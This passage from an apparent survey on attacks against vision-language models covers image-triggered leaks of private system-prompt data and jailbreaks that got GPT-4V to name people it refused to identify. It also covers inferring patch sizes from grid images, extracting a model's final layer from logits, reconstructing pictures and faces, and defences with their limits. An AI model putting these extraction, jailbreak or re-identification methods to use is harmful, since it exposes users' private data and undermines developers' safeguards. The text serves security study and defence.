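The researchers gave six models system prompts containing invented user profiles, with details such as health conditions and financial events, and told the models not to reveal them. There were ten profiles with ten target facts each. The attacker's image showed the beginning of the desired answer instead of asking for the information. The model tended to continue that answer, just as it tends to continue an opening that agrees to the request in a jailbreak attack.

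The attack succeeded 95% of the time on average. Its success rate was at least 99% on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open Qwen models, and 90% on Claude Opus 4.7. An attempt counted as a success only if the model copied a private value from its context, so this is much stronger evidence that an image can trigger copying in current commercial models than the email-command test on LLaVA was.

*Repeat-After-Me* presents the attack as a new way to steal system prompts, but the experiment tested only whether the model would supply the values of facts the attacker had chosen in advance. Someone who wants a company's instructions doesn't know which rules they contain, and needs the model to reproduce a long text with its conditions and exceptions. An attack that recovers a medical diagnosis 99% of the time might do poorly on a prompt of several thousand tokens.

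Two other studies are related but don't show whether images help to extract system prompts. In one, *Multimodal Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yeo and Choi (2025) tested image injection and prompt leakage separately and never used an image to request the prompt. GPT-4o followed the instruction in the image and Claude 3 followed it only partly, but both revealed their system prompts in the leakage test. Yeo and Choi call their success rates indicative because they kept incomplete records of early runs.

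Jica, Verberne and colleagues (2026), in *Walking the Embedding Space*, used images to steal other images from a system that looks up pictures in a private collection and returns one to the user. They put the instruction to copy the retrieved picture inside the image they submitted and kept the typed message harmless. A single run of 2,500 queries reconstructed up to 611 different radiology images. The attack worked almost as well with the instruction in the image as in the typed message, which suggests that a request for a system prompt might also work from inside an image. But results from a system that returns pictures are weak evidence of whether a model will reveal its instructions as text. The Cisco researchers had also found that GPT-4o and Claude complied less often when typed jailbreaks were turned into pictures.

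When a typed request already recovers 99% of prompts, an image can add at most one percentage point. An image could help more against models that resist typed requests, such as GPT-4.1 in Das and colleagues' tests, and against applications that filter only typed text. *Repeat-After-Me* found that an image can make a text injection succeed where the text alone fails, which is the best sign that images can help in some of these cases.

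Images help a third-party attacker less in extracting system prompts than in stealing conversations. A developer's instructions are usually the same for every customer, so an attacker can open the application as an ordinary user and ask for them. Planting an image for someone else to upload is worthwhile mainly when the attacker can't use the application, or when the system prompt contains information about the victim, such as ChatGPT's record of recent conversations or the profiles in *Repeat-After-Me*.

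### Whether a system prompt should be secret

Many companies treat their system prompts as confidential. *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Microsoft's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for reporting security flaws, covered leaks of Copilot's internal prompts. A prompt can take a lot of work to write, and a competitor could copy it. Zheng and colleagues also see extraction as reconnaissance for a larger attack, because a prompt may reveal the model's tools, its reasons for refusing and the exceptions to its rules. For example, an attacker who learns that a model gives fuller answers in an educational context can pretend to be a teacher.

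Wu and colleagues tested whether a stolen system prompt helps with jailbreaks. They showed GPT-4V photographs of 100 public figures, whom it refused to identify when asked directly. They then had the model turn the extracted prompt into jailbreak requests and improve them using the target's answers. The resulting English requests got GPT-4V to name a person for 59% of the photographs, and for 99% after the researchers edited the requests by hand. These percentages include wrong names, and the shares of correct names were 52% and 95%. Without the extracted prompt, the attacking model produced no working jailbreak in two rounds.

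This is evidence that the text was useful, but not that it was genuine, because a plausible invented list of rules might also have helped the attacking model work out what to argue against. Wu and colleagues observe that a paraphrase of the prompt works too, so an attacker may need only the gist of the rules. Keeping the exact wording secret offers little protection if attackers can learn the gist from what the model refuses.

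The opposing view is that developers should write prompts that would do little harm if published. Serpa and colleagues report that the security organisation OWASP advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret, use it as a security control, or store passwords or access keys in it. Serpa and colleagues add that ordinary software outside the model should enforce any critical rule. A leaked prompt could still help an attacker plan, but it wouldn't give them access to anything. xAI already publishes Grok's prompts, and public collections on the code-sharing site GitHub contain what are said to be the extracted prompts of more than 30 other AI products.

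The extraction results support this view, as do experiments in which the model never repeats the secret. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave models a secret word and asked them to write a story without revealing it. The models tended to steer away from the word, and a second model could often use this avoidance to match two stories to their secrets. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models mostly wrote the same few jokes whatever the word was.

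Fairoze and colleagues, who recovered secret digits from ordinary answers, found that an attacker doesn't need to know how the developer worded the confidentiality instruction. They trained their guessing program on answers given under one wording and tested it on answers given under four others. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the program guessed 70.3% of digits correctly with the original wording and at least 65.6% with each of the others, compared with 10% by chance.

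## What images can reveal about architecture, weights and training data

A model can copy text from its context window, but it can't copy its weights, because they aren't in the window. Its answers can still give clues about the weights. For example, if f(x) = 3x, an input of 2 gives 6. That output doesn't describe the function, but anyone who can choose x and see the result can divide it by x to get the multiplier, 3.

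Forcing the model's output doesn't get around this. An attacker using Behaviour Matching to make a model write its patch size would have to put the right number in the target sentence, so they would need to know it already. They could force only the start of the sentence and let the model finish it, but the number might then be a guess, like the wrong developer names that some models gave in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

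Outsiders therefore have to infer a model's internals from its behaviour, as with the multiplier, or get data that the operator normally keeps inside the system.

### Grids that are hard to count

Hu and colleagues measured patch sizes with pictures of coloured grids. Each picture is a six-by-six grid, with each cell randomly given one of eight colours. The model has to say how many cells there are along each side. People can do this at a glance, but the accuracy of GPT and Claude models drops sharply at certain cell sizes.

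Suppose that the encoder's patches are 14 pixels wide and the cells are 42. Exactly three patches fit across each cell, so every patch contains a single colour and every edge between cells falls between two patches. If the cells are 45 pixels wide, the first edge falls inside the fourth patch, which then has three columns of one colour and eleven of the next. Hu and colleagues argue that models count cells by detecting edges inside patches and lose their best cue when there are none. This happens whenever

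D = kP

where D is the width of a cell, P is the patch size and k is any whole number. As the cells get larger, accuracy should drop at regular intervals, and the interval is the patch size.

Hu and colleagues say the edges are erased at tokenization, and compare this to language models' trouble counting the letters in "strawberry", where tokens hide the individual letters. "Erased" is probably too strong for these grids. The encoder receives both the colours and the positions of the patches, so a solid red patch next to a solid blue one still shows where the edge is. The failure more likely comes from how models have learned to use this information, so better training might remove it. Claude 4.5 reasons better than Claude 3.7 but still fails in the same way.

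The number of colours also matters. With many colours, a model can count the different colours in one row and ignore the edges. With too few, the task is so hard that the model guesses at every cell size.

Four sets of results showed regular drops without any further preparation of the pictures:

| Model | Cell widths with low accuracy (pixels) | Inferred patch size (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 48, 64, 80 | 16 |
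| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | about 42, 56, 70, 84, 98 | 14 |
| Claude 3.7 and 4.5 | 28, 42, 56, 70, 84 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 32, 48, 64, 80 | 16 |

Hu and colleagues also used a statistical test, because people can easily see spurious patterns in a jagged curve. For each candidate period, they compared accuracy at multiples of that period with accuracy at all other cell sizes. They then shuffled the accuracies at random many times and counted how often an equally large drop occurred by chance. For GPT-4.1 mini, a period of 16 had a p-value of 0.0001, and the next best candidate, 8, had 0.01. For Claude 3.7, 14 was the strongest candidate, although 21 was also significant, which is unsurprising because 42 and 84 are multiples of both.

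### The GPT-4o case

GPT-4o's accuracy showed no regular drops, which suggested that the system scales every picture to one fixed size. A six-by-six grid that fills the picture would then always have cells a sixth of the final width, whatever their original size.

To bring the pattern back, Hu and colleagues placed the grid in the top-left corner of a larger black canvas, L pixels wide. If the system scales the whole canvas to S pixels, a cell of D pixels becomes D × S/L pixels wide. Accuracy should drop when this is a multiple of P, so the period measured in original pixels is

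T = PL/S, which gives S/P = L/T

With a canvas of 448 pixels, accuracy fell at cell widths of 28, 42, 56 and 70, a period of 14. The resized picture is therefore 448/14 = 32 patches wide. If so, canvases of 480, 512 and 544 pixels should give periods of 15, 16 and 17, and they did when tested.

The extra canvases were needed because the result on the 448-pixel canvas was ambiguous. A period of 21 had the same p-value as 14 and a larger standardised drop. But a true period of 21 would have grown to 24 on the 512-pixel canvas, where 16 clearly scored best on the test.

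A ratio of 32 still leaves several possibilities, including a 448-pixel picture with 14-pixel patches and a 512-pixel picture with 16-pixel patches. To choose between them, Hu and colleagues sent each picture at an arbitrary size, sent it again resized to each candidate size, and compared the answers. If the system resizes pictures to 512 pixels, a copy already at 512 should reach the encoder in nearly the same form as the original, while a copy at 448 is resampled again. The true size should therefore reproduce the original answer more often.

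They compared 512 with 448 on 1,200 pictures. Only the 512-pixel version reproduced the original answer in 320 cases, and only the 448-pixel version did in 109. The other 771 were ties. The test statistic is

z = (320 − 109) / √(320 + 109) ≈ 10.2

which is far above the threshold of 3.1. The 512-pixel version also clearly beat 480 and 544, while those two and 448 hardly differed from one another. Hu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o scales pictures to 512 × 512 pixels and cuts them into patches of 512/32 = 16 pixels.

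The full measurement took about 48,000 queries, with 1,200 pictures at each of some 40 cell sizes. According to Hu and colleagues, the pattern is already visible with about 200 pictures per size, which would cost roughly $10 to $50.

The method depends on a stable rule for preparing images. If a system crops pictures according to their content or varies the resizing at random, the period may never settle, in which case the researchers say the values can't be identified. An attacker can detect cropping by putting marks near the edges of a picture and asking the model whether they are there.

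### Checking the inferred values

Anyone can check the results for open models against the published configurations. The most useful check is InternVL 3.5, which resizes pictures to a fixed size, as GPT-4o appears to. The grid test again gave a ratio of 32, but the consistency test gave 448 pixels, which makes the patches 14 pixels wide. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes the same arrangement in a smaller InternVL 3.5 model, with a 448-pixel input and a 32 × 32 grid of patches. The 448-pixel result also shows that the consistency test isn't simply biased towards 512.

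Hu and colleagues could not check their values for the closed models against a published configuration, but provider documentation now allows a partial check. According to OpenAI's *Images and vision*, the low-detail setting, which the researchers used by default, gives the model a 512 × 512 version of the picture. This matches the resolution they inferred for GPT-4o. The documentation doesn't confirm the patch size, because OpenAI charges 85 tokens for such a picture, whereas dividing it into 16-pixel patches would produce 1,024 patches. The model may merge patches, or the price may have little to do with the number of patches.

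For the other closed models, the published unit is twice the inferred patch size. OpenAI counts 32-pixel squares for GPT-4.1 mini, whose inferred patch size is 16 pixels, and Anthropic counts 28-pixel squares for Claude, whose inferred patch size is 14. This is probably because the models merge each two-by-two block of patches into one token, as Qwen's open models do, but neither company's documentation confirms it. The measurements also fit the smaller values better. If Claude's patches were 28 pixels wide, only every second edge of a grid with 42-pixel cells would fall between patches, so that grid should have been easier than one with 28-pixel cells, but Hu and colleagues found pronounced drops at both.

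The GPT-4.1 mini results fit this explanation less well. OpenAI's description of the low-detail setting applies to that model too. If it also received a 512 × 512 version of every picture, cell size should have made no difference without a canvas, but it did. The researchers may have used another setting for this model, or the documentation may simplify what happens to small pictures.

Some of this information could be inferred from public documentation. Around the time of Claude 3.7, Anthropic's documentation gave the estimated number of tokens as width × height / 750, or about one token for each 27.4 × 27.4 pixel square. It also listed the largest images that Claude would accept without resizing. Three of the five sizes (1092 × 1092, 896 × 1344 and 784 × 1568) have dimensions that are multiples of 28, so a careful reader could have guessed that the unit was 28 pixels.

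The same is true of newer models. An example in OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives 35,344 patches for a 6000 × 6000 image on GPT-5.6. That is 188 × 188, the number of 32-pixel squares needed to cover the image. An attacker can therefore look up much of what the grid test was designed to find, though not whether the encoder's own patches are smaller than the published unit.

### What an attacker gains from knowing the preprocessing

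Hu and colleagues tested whether an attacker who knows the target's resizing rule can compensate for the distortion that resizing causes. They optimised images on three open vision encoders, with ε = 8/255, to make GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 name an object the attacker chose.

The standard attack ignores the target's resizing rule. The new one applies that rule during the optimisation and also tries to make the picture fail on a second model. In simplified form, it looks for the pixel change δ that minimises

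ℓ(π_A(x + δ)) − α ℓ(π_B(x + δ))

where x is the original picture, π_A and π_B are the preprocessing steps of the target and the other model, and α sets the weight of the second term. The loss ℓ is low when the open encoders respond to the picture as the attacker wants. The first term therefore favours changes that survive the target's resizing, and the second favours changes that the other model's resizing destroys.

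| Attack | Success on GPT-4o | Success on Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.5% | 13.5% |
| Aimed at GPT-4o, sparing Claude | 86.5% | 4.5% |
| Aimed at Claude, sparing GPT-4o | 62.5% | 18.5% |

With 1,000 pictures, both gains on the intended target are larger than chance would normally produce. The second row also shows that one picture can fool GPT-4o while usually leaving Claude unaffected. This could help an attacker when one model screens pictures before another answers questions about them, although Hu and colleagues did not test this setup.

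The experiment is weaker evidence that stealing the patch size is dangerous. The formula uses the resizing rule but not the patch size, and OpenAI's documentation now gives the 512-pixel resolution the formula needs for GPT-4o. Unlike the standard attack, the new one also includes the target's preprocessing and tries to avoid affecting another model, and the published comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

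The results for Claude suggest that resizing is only a small part of what makes transfer difficult. Even an attack designed for Claude's preprocessing failed on more than four in five images. Differences between Claude's encoder and the open ones, or differences in training, may matter more.

### Recovering weights from logits

A model's billions of weights are far more to recover than its patch size, which is a single number. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used numerical outputs, not images, to extract the final layer of two closed commercial models, OpenAI's ada and babbage, for under $20.

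At the end of its computation, a language model has a vector of length h, called the hidden dimension or width. It multiplies this vector by a matrix W to get one logit for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h. In the smallest LLaMA model, for example, h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. All 32,000 logits therefore depend on only 4,096 numbers, which limits the combinations of logits that can occur.

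A toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two shows how this reveals the width. Let its final matrix be

| Token | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2 | −1 |

Suppose that three prompts lead to the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0). The attacker can't see the matrix or these vectors, only the logits:

| Prompt | A | B | C | D |
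|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Third | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The third row is twice the second minus the first. Any further prompt would also give some combination of the first two rows, because every row comes from two hidden numbers. The table therefore has two independent rows, or a rank of two, and the attacker learns that the width is two.

The same reasoning works for a real model, except that rounding errors keep the rows from being exact combinations of one another. So Carlini and colleagues calculated the table's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for the point where they fall sharply. On five of six open models, the estimated number of dimensions was within one of the true value. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of 768, and they found that the model effectively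 uses only 757 dimensions.

An attacker can also recover the final matrix W from the logits, but only up to a transformation. In the toy model, doubling every weight in W and halving every hidden vector would leave the logits unchanged, so no number of queries could distinguish the two versions. In general, the attacker recovers W·G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix.

Commercial providers did not return all the logits, so Carlini and colleagues had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the score of any token they chose. By adding a large bias B to four tokens at a time, the attacker could push them into the top five beside the usual favourite. If y is the log-probability the API returns and z is the original logit, then for a boosted token i and the favourite R,

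zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

By repeating this for other groups of four tokens, the attacker gets every token's logit relative to that of the most likely token. Finding only the width takes fewer queries, because the attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than h tokens.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
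| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for these tests and confirmed that all five widths were correct, so this is better evidence than the inferred patch sizes. It asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models, and they deleted the extracted weights afterwards. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive, so it is mainly of historical interest as an attack on current products.

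The attack recovered only a small part of the model even when it worked. In a model the size of the smallest LLaMA, the final matrix has 32,000 × 4,096 ≈ 131 million weights, about 2% of the model's seven billion. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because the operations there are not linear and the rank argument no longer applies.

The attack used no images. It varies the prompts only to produce different hidden vectors, and a few random tokens do this more efficiently than an image would. Images also can't replace the logits when an application returns only text.

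Image inputs might help an attacker extract a model's weights, though nobody appears to have demonstrated this. Earlier researchers extracted complete copies of small networks by changing the input slightly and measuring how the output changed. Carlini and colleagues list several reasons why this fails on large language models, including that their inputs are whole tokens, which an attacker can't change slightly. An attacker can change pixels by small amounts, so image inputs partly remove that obstacle. The others remain, including the models' size, their more complicated layers and the limited precision of their outputs.

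### Reconstructing a user's picture from stored tokens

The vectors that a model computes from a picture can also leak information to anyone who can read them. Systems often store these vectors to avoid reprocessing the picture at every turn, and may also log them or send them between machines. In *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who tries to reconstruct the original picture from the stored vectors.

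One study compared ordinary vision-language models with two that have no separate vision encoder, Gemma 4 and Fuyu. These two models turn each image patch into a token through a nearly linear operation. If the token's vector is long enough, the operation can preserve almost all the pixel values, so another program can learn to reverse it.

Zhou and colleagues trained a decoder on 96 synthetic document pages and the vectors each model had computed for them. They gave it the vectors for 24 new pages, each containing a five-character access code that had not appeared in training. One program looked for the code in the reconstructed picture and another tried to read it, and only an exact match counted. If the codes could use any letter or digit, there would be about 60 million possibilities, so lucky guesses couldn't explain the successes.

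| Model | Vision encoder | Codes recovered, first test | Codes recovered, larger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | No | 21 of 24 | 42 of 48 |
| Fuyu | No | 22 of 24 | 46 of 48 |
| Qwen3-VL | Yes | 0 of 24 | 0 of 48 |
| InternVL | Yes | 0 of 24 | 0 of 48 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Yes | Not tested | 0 of 48 |

For every model, the attack almost always located the code on the page. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a vision encoder keeps the general layout but discards the fine detail needed to read letters.

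In experiments on Gemma 4, the spacing of the tokens mattered more than the amount of data. The model represented each page as a grid of 12 × 22 tokens. When the researchers shortened every token's vector to less than a third of its length but kept the grid, the attack still recovered 16 of 24 codes. When they averaged the grid down to 6 × 11, it recovered none. Horizontal detail mattered more than vertical detail, as one would expect for text that runs across the page. The attack read 30% of individual characters from a 6 × 22 grid but only 20% from a 12 × 11 grid, although both have 132 tokens.

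On harder pages, where similar-looking codes surrounded the target, the attack still recovered 15 of 24 codes. On public receipts and invoices, which the decoder had not seen in training, it recovered mostly layout and an occasional readable word.

Zhou and colleagues also reconstructed image structure from the key-value cache, the intermediate vectors that serving systems commonly store to speed up generation. Edge similarity between the original and reconstructed pictures was 0.42 for the first layer, compared with 0.0045 when they scrambled the token positions. This shows that the cache holds recognisable visual information, but it is weaker evidence than reading a code.

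The zeros for models with encoders don't establish that their stored tokens are safe. Qwen3-VL and InternVL can read text in pictures, and their language models read it from the encoder's tokens, so those tokens must keep some information about the letters, at least when the picture is large enough. An attacker who has stolen tokens from an open model might not need a decoder, and could instead feed them into another copy of the model and ask it to transcribe the page. Zhou and colleagues showed only that one type of decoder, trained on at most 192 pages, could not recover the codes.

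This attack exposes a user's private picture, although the attacker gets it from the model's internal vectors. The attacker doesn't upload anything to the victim's system but needs access to caches, logs or traffic inside the service, which a person using a chat application doesn't have.

### Reconstructing faces from the weights

In a model inversion attack, an attacker who has a model's weights tries to reconstruct its training data. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2025) applied this attack to vision-language models that had learned to name people in photographs.

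The calculation resembles the one that forces a chosen sentence, except that the target is a person's name, given in answer to a question about who is in the picture. An unrestricted search over pixels could produce a picture that triggers the name without looking like anyone. Nguyen and colleagues therefore searched only among pictures that a face generator could produce, after training on public photographs. They looked for the generator setting w that minimises

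β₁ℓ₁(G(w)) + β₂ℓ₂(G(w)) + … + βₘℓₘ(G(w))

where G(w) is the generated face, ℓᵢ is the loss for token i of the name, and βᵢ is the weight given to that token. A token gets more weight when the model pays more attention to the picture while producing it. Some parts of a name follow almost automatically from the parts before them, so they provide little information about the face.

In most of the experiments, the researchers first fine-tuned the models on the private data they wanted to recover. They used photographs of 530 people from one collection and 1,000 from another, along with a collection of 120 dog breeds. Human evaluators then compared each reconstruction with real pictures of the target and answered yes or no when asked if both showed the same individual. The share of yes answers ranged from 53.42% to 61.21%, depending on the model and dataset. The paper's headline figure is the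 highest of these, from LLaVA-1.6-7B on the larger set of people.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often the judges would accept a face of the wrong person. They also varied much less than the acceptance rates from Gemini 2.0 Flash. For example, Gemini accepted only 32.03% of the reconstructions from Qwen2.5-VL, while people accepted 54.48%. A classifier provides better evidence that the attack recovered something about particular people. It picked the right person out of 530 for 37.62% of LLaVA's reconstructions, compared with about 0.2% for random guessing.

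Even then, the attack produces a likeness, not a particular training photograph. Making the model output the right name is also much easier than making the face look right. The best method's pictures triggered the target name more than 95% of the time, so many of them were adversarial images that produced the right name from the model but not from the classifier.

Nguyen and colleagues also attacked the public versions of LLaVA-1.6-7B and MiniGPT-v2 without fine-tuning them first. They show reconstructions of celebrities that resemble pictures in the training data, but give no success rate for these models. Celebrities probably appear in many training pictures, so the examples don't show that someone who appears only once would be at similar risk.

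The attack requires the weights and internal activations, so the attacker runs the model on their own computer and feeds it the candidate faces there. A customer of a closed model can't do this by uploading images. The attack therefore mainly concerns companies that fine-tune a model on private pictures and then release it.

The routes to a model's internals differ in the access they require and in the role an image plays:

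| What leaks | Access needed | Evidence | Is an image the means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing rule and patch size | Ordinary queries and text answers | Hu and colleagues recovered known values from open models. Their values for closed models largely fit later documentation. | Yes, pictures of grids |
| Width and final layer | Control over logit bias; log-probabilities make it cheaper | Carlini and colleagues found five widths that OpenAI confirmed. Providers have since changed their APIs. | No |
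| All the weights of a large model | Possession of the weights; no demonstrated route through an API | Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way past the final layer. | No |
| A user's picture, from stored visual tokens | Read access to caches, logs or internal traffic | Zhou and colleagues recovered most codes from two encoder-free models and none from three models with encoders. | No, the picture is what leaks |
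| Likenesses of people in the training data | The weights and internal activations | Nguyen and colleagues had 53% to 61% of reconstructions accepted by human judges, all from fine-tuned models. | Partly, as candidates in the attacker's own calculation |

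## Defences and what each one stops

Developers can defend a vision-language model by altering the image before the model receives it, training the model to resist attacks, or limiting what its output can do. Jiang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that defences often lagged behind attacks because most defences addressed a single type of input. No single defence stops every attack, since optimised pixels and legible words need different countermeasures, and some obstacles that stop a third party do not stop a user who is the attacker.

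### Noise, compression and resizing

An optimised image depends on its exact pixel values, so the easiest defence is to alter them. Fu (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, calls this kind of method training-free because it changes the input or its vectors rather than the model.

Bailey and colleagues tried two such defences on images that forced LLaVA-13B to write a fixed sentence. One added a random amount to every colour value, and the other saved the image as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail to make files smaller. They increased the strength of each defence and recorded how often the sentence still appeared.

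Images optimised with the attack in a moving square still worked after strong noise and heavy compression. When the whole image was altered, attacks with larger perturbation budgets withstood more noise. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the moving-square attacks may work through the readable words and objects in the squares, which noise does little to hide. The defences therefore worked worst on the images that a person would notice most easily.

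Random noise would hardly affect an attack on a purely linear model, so the small-budget images, which noise can disable, must rely on more delicate combinations of pixels.

Bailey and colleagues call these tests preliminary. They used a small set of instructions and didn't optimise any image to survive the defences. An attacker could optimise such an image by applying random noise or compression at every step and keeping only the changes that work on average. The UltraBreak jailbreaks already use random shifts, rotations and resizing in this way, and Aichberger and colleagues optimised their images through an approximation of the target's image-shrinking step.

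Disturbing the pixels also does little to stop instructions written in large, clear text. Blur strong enough to make an instruction illegible will also make the user's documents illegible. Resizing can even help the attacker, as Trail of Bits showed with messages that appear only when the system shrinks the picture.

### Reading the text first

A developer can defend against instructions written in an image by running text recognition on each resized picture and passing the words to the filter that checks typed messages. This does little against optimised pixels.

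Detecting text in a picture is easier than deciding whether it is an attack. A photographed to-do list and a screenshot of an email from the user's manager both contain harmless instructions. Suppose that one picture in 10,000 contains an injected instruction, and that a filter catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of harmless pictures. In 10,000 pictures, it will flag about 100 harmless ones and, on average, 0.95 attacks. More than 99% of its alarms will be false, so a service that blocks every flagged picture will mostly inconvenience ordinary users.

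### Robust vision encoders

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while training it. In each round, they search for the pixel change that does the most damage, then adjust the weights to reduce that damage.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, applied this to CLIP, the vision encoder in LLaVA-1.5 and many other open models. Their method, FARE, looks for the encoder φ that minimises

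Σᵢ max ‖φ(zᵢ) − φ₀(xᵢ)‖², where the maximum is over all zᵢ with ‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here xᵢ is an ordinary picture, zᵢ is an altered version of it, and φ₀ is the original encoder. The search finds the altered picture whose vector is furthest from the one φ₀ gives xᵢ, and training adjusts the new encoder to reduce that distance. The new encoder's vectors for ordinary pictures also stay close to the old ones, so a developer can swap it in without retraining the projector or the language model. The extra training used about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP, so adversarial training can take less computation than Fu's overview suggests.

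Schlarmann and colleagues tested the encoders in LLaVA-1.5-7B. For forced outputs, they used six target strings, including a link and an email command, with 25 pictures each. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained the exact string. For jailbreaks, they used the method and the 40 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues.

| Test | Original encoder | FARE trained at 2/255 | FARE trained at 4/255 |
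|---|---|---|---|
| Forced string, attack at 2/255 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Forced string, attack at 4/255 | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Harmful requests answered, ordinary picture | 12 of 40 | not tested | 13 of 40 |
| Harmful requests answered, attack at 16/255 | 24 of 40 | not tested | 15 of 40 |
| Harmful requests answered, attack at 64/255 | 36 of 40 | not tested | 23 of 40 |
| General questions about pictures, no attack | 74.5% correct | 71.7% | 68.3% |
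| General questions about pictures, attack at 4/255 | 0.0% correct | 23.0% | 30.5% |
| Questions about text in pictures, no attack | 37.1% correct | 31.9% | 27.6% |
| Questions about text in pictures, attack at 4/255 | 0.0% correct | 9.1% | 10.9% |

(The original encoder failed every time at 2/255, a budget at which Bailey and colleagues' images never worked. Their images had to work for many different questions, which probably explains much of the difference.)

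The paper says that hidden attacks by a third party "are no longer possible" with the new encoder. The results support this for attacks that try to force an exact string with a perturbation budget of up to 4/255, but not for attacks that only aim to make the model answer wrongly. With the stronger encoder, an attack at 4/255 still cut accuracy on general questions by more than half.

The encoder gives less protection against jailbreaks, because a user attacking the model has no reason to keep the changes to the image small. With changes of up to 64/255, the model answered ten more requests than it did with an ordinary picture. Schlarmann and colleagues warn that these figures may overstate the protection, since better jailbreak methods might get more requests answered.

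The defence reduces accuracy in ordinary use mostly when the model has to read. With the stronger encoder, the model gave about a quarter fewer correct answers to questions about text in pictures, even without an attack. This loss matters most for an assistant that handles forms and screenshots.

Later projects have trained larger robust encoders and attacked them at 8/255. An example in *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) suggests that text remains a weak point. The model describes a clock with the word "Kirkland" on it before the attack, and a clock with the word "Kestrel" afterwards. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares several robust encoders, including FARE, also at 8/255. Progress on simpler vision systems has been slow. Bailey and colleagues note that on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, the best accuracy under attack at 8/255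 rose only from 65.88% in October 2020 to 70.69% in August 2023.

There is also some disagreement about whether the encoder is the right place to defend. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) examined attacks on 200 photographs using the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate vectors at each layer into scores for possible output tokens. The language model amplified the corrupted signal from the encoder for some photographs and suppressed it for others. The paper concludes that resistance comes mainly from the language model, and that defending only the pixels or the encoder will probably miss the part of the model that determines its answer.

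The FARE results show that changing the encoder alone can still stop an attack. Both findings can hold if a robust encoder prevents most of the corruption and the language model determines what happens to the rest.

### What a certificate guarantees

All the defences so far rest on tests, and a new attack might do better than the ones in the test. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter a result. The most practical method for large models is randomised smoothing, in which the system runs the model on many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common result. If that result has probability p, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no attack can change it within a distance of

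R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The proof works because a small change to the picture barely moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so a clear majority can't flip.

Smoothing needs a fixed set of possible results, which free text doesn't provide. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore used a second model to label each answer as harmful or harmless. They tested this on LLaVA-1.6 with Qi and colleagues' harmful requests and noise of σ = 0.5. If 99% of the noisy copies of an image lead to harmless answers, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16.

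A radius of 1.16 is small, because R measures the square root of the summed squared changes over the whole picture. On a 224 × 224 picture with values from 0 to 1, changing every value by ε gives a distance of ε × √150,528 ≈ 388ε. At 8/255, this is about 12, ten times the radius. The radius covers a uniform change of only about 0.8/255.

Raising p helps little, because doubling the radius would require 99.9998% of the copies to give harmless answers. Even if every copy gave a harmless answer in a test of 10,000, statistical uncertainty would limit the radius to about 1.6, or roughly 1/255 per value. In Bailey and colleagues' refusal test, changes of that size raised compliance only from 4% to 10%. Stronger noise would increase the radius, but σ = 0.5 is already half the full brightness range, which leaves the picture too unclear for the model to read an invoice, though it can still refuse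 a request.

The certificate still rules out some real attacks, such as Carlini and colleagues' toxic-text images for LLaVA, which had an average change of 0.86 by the same kind of measure. But a 60-pixel attack region with unrestricted values can exceed the radius many times over, and so can an uploaded image of coloured static.

The proof also depends on the judge. Seferis and colleagues show that if the judge mislabels a share e of answers, and the measured share of harmless answers is at least q, the true share is at least

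(q − e) / (1 − 2e)

This is never below q when q is above one half and e is below one half, so they conclude that developers can ignore the judge's mistakes. But the formula assumes that the judge mislabels harmful and harmless answers at the same rate. If the judge labels 40% of harmful answers as harmless and never makes the opposite mistake, it will report that 70% of answers are harmless when only half are, and the certificate will be wrong.

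Smoothing takes a moderate amount of compute when the sample is small. On four data-centre GPUs, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and gave about half the radius of 10,000 copies, while 1,000 took about 38 seconds. Smoothing can guarantee that an attack won't change a refusal only if the model already refuses the request. One of the requests shown in the paper got no certificate because the model mostly gave harmful answers to it.

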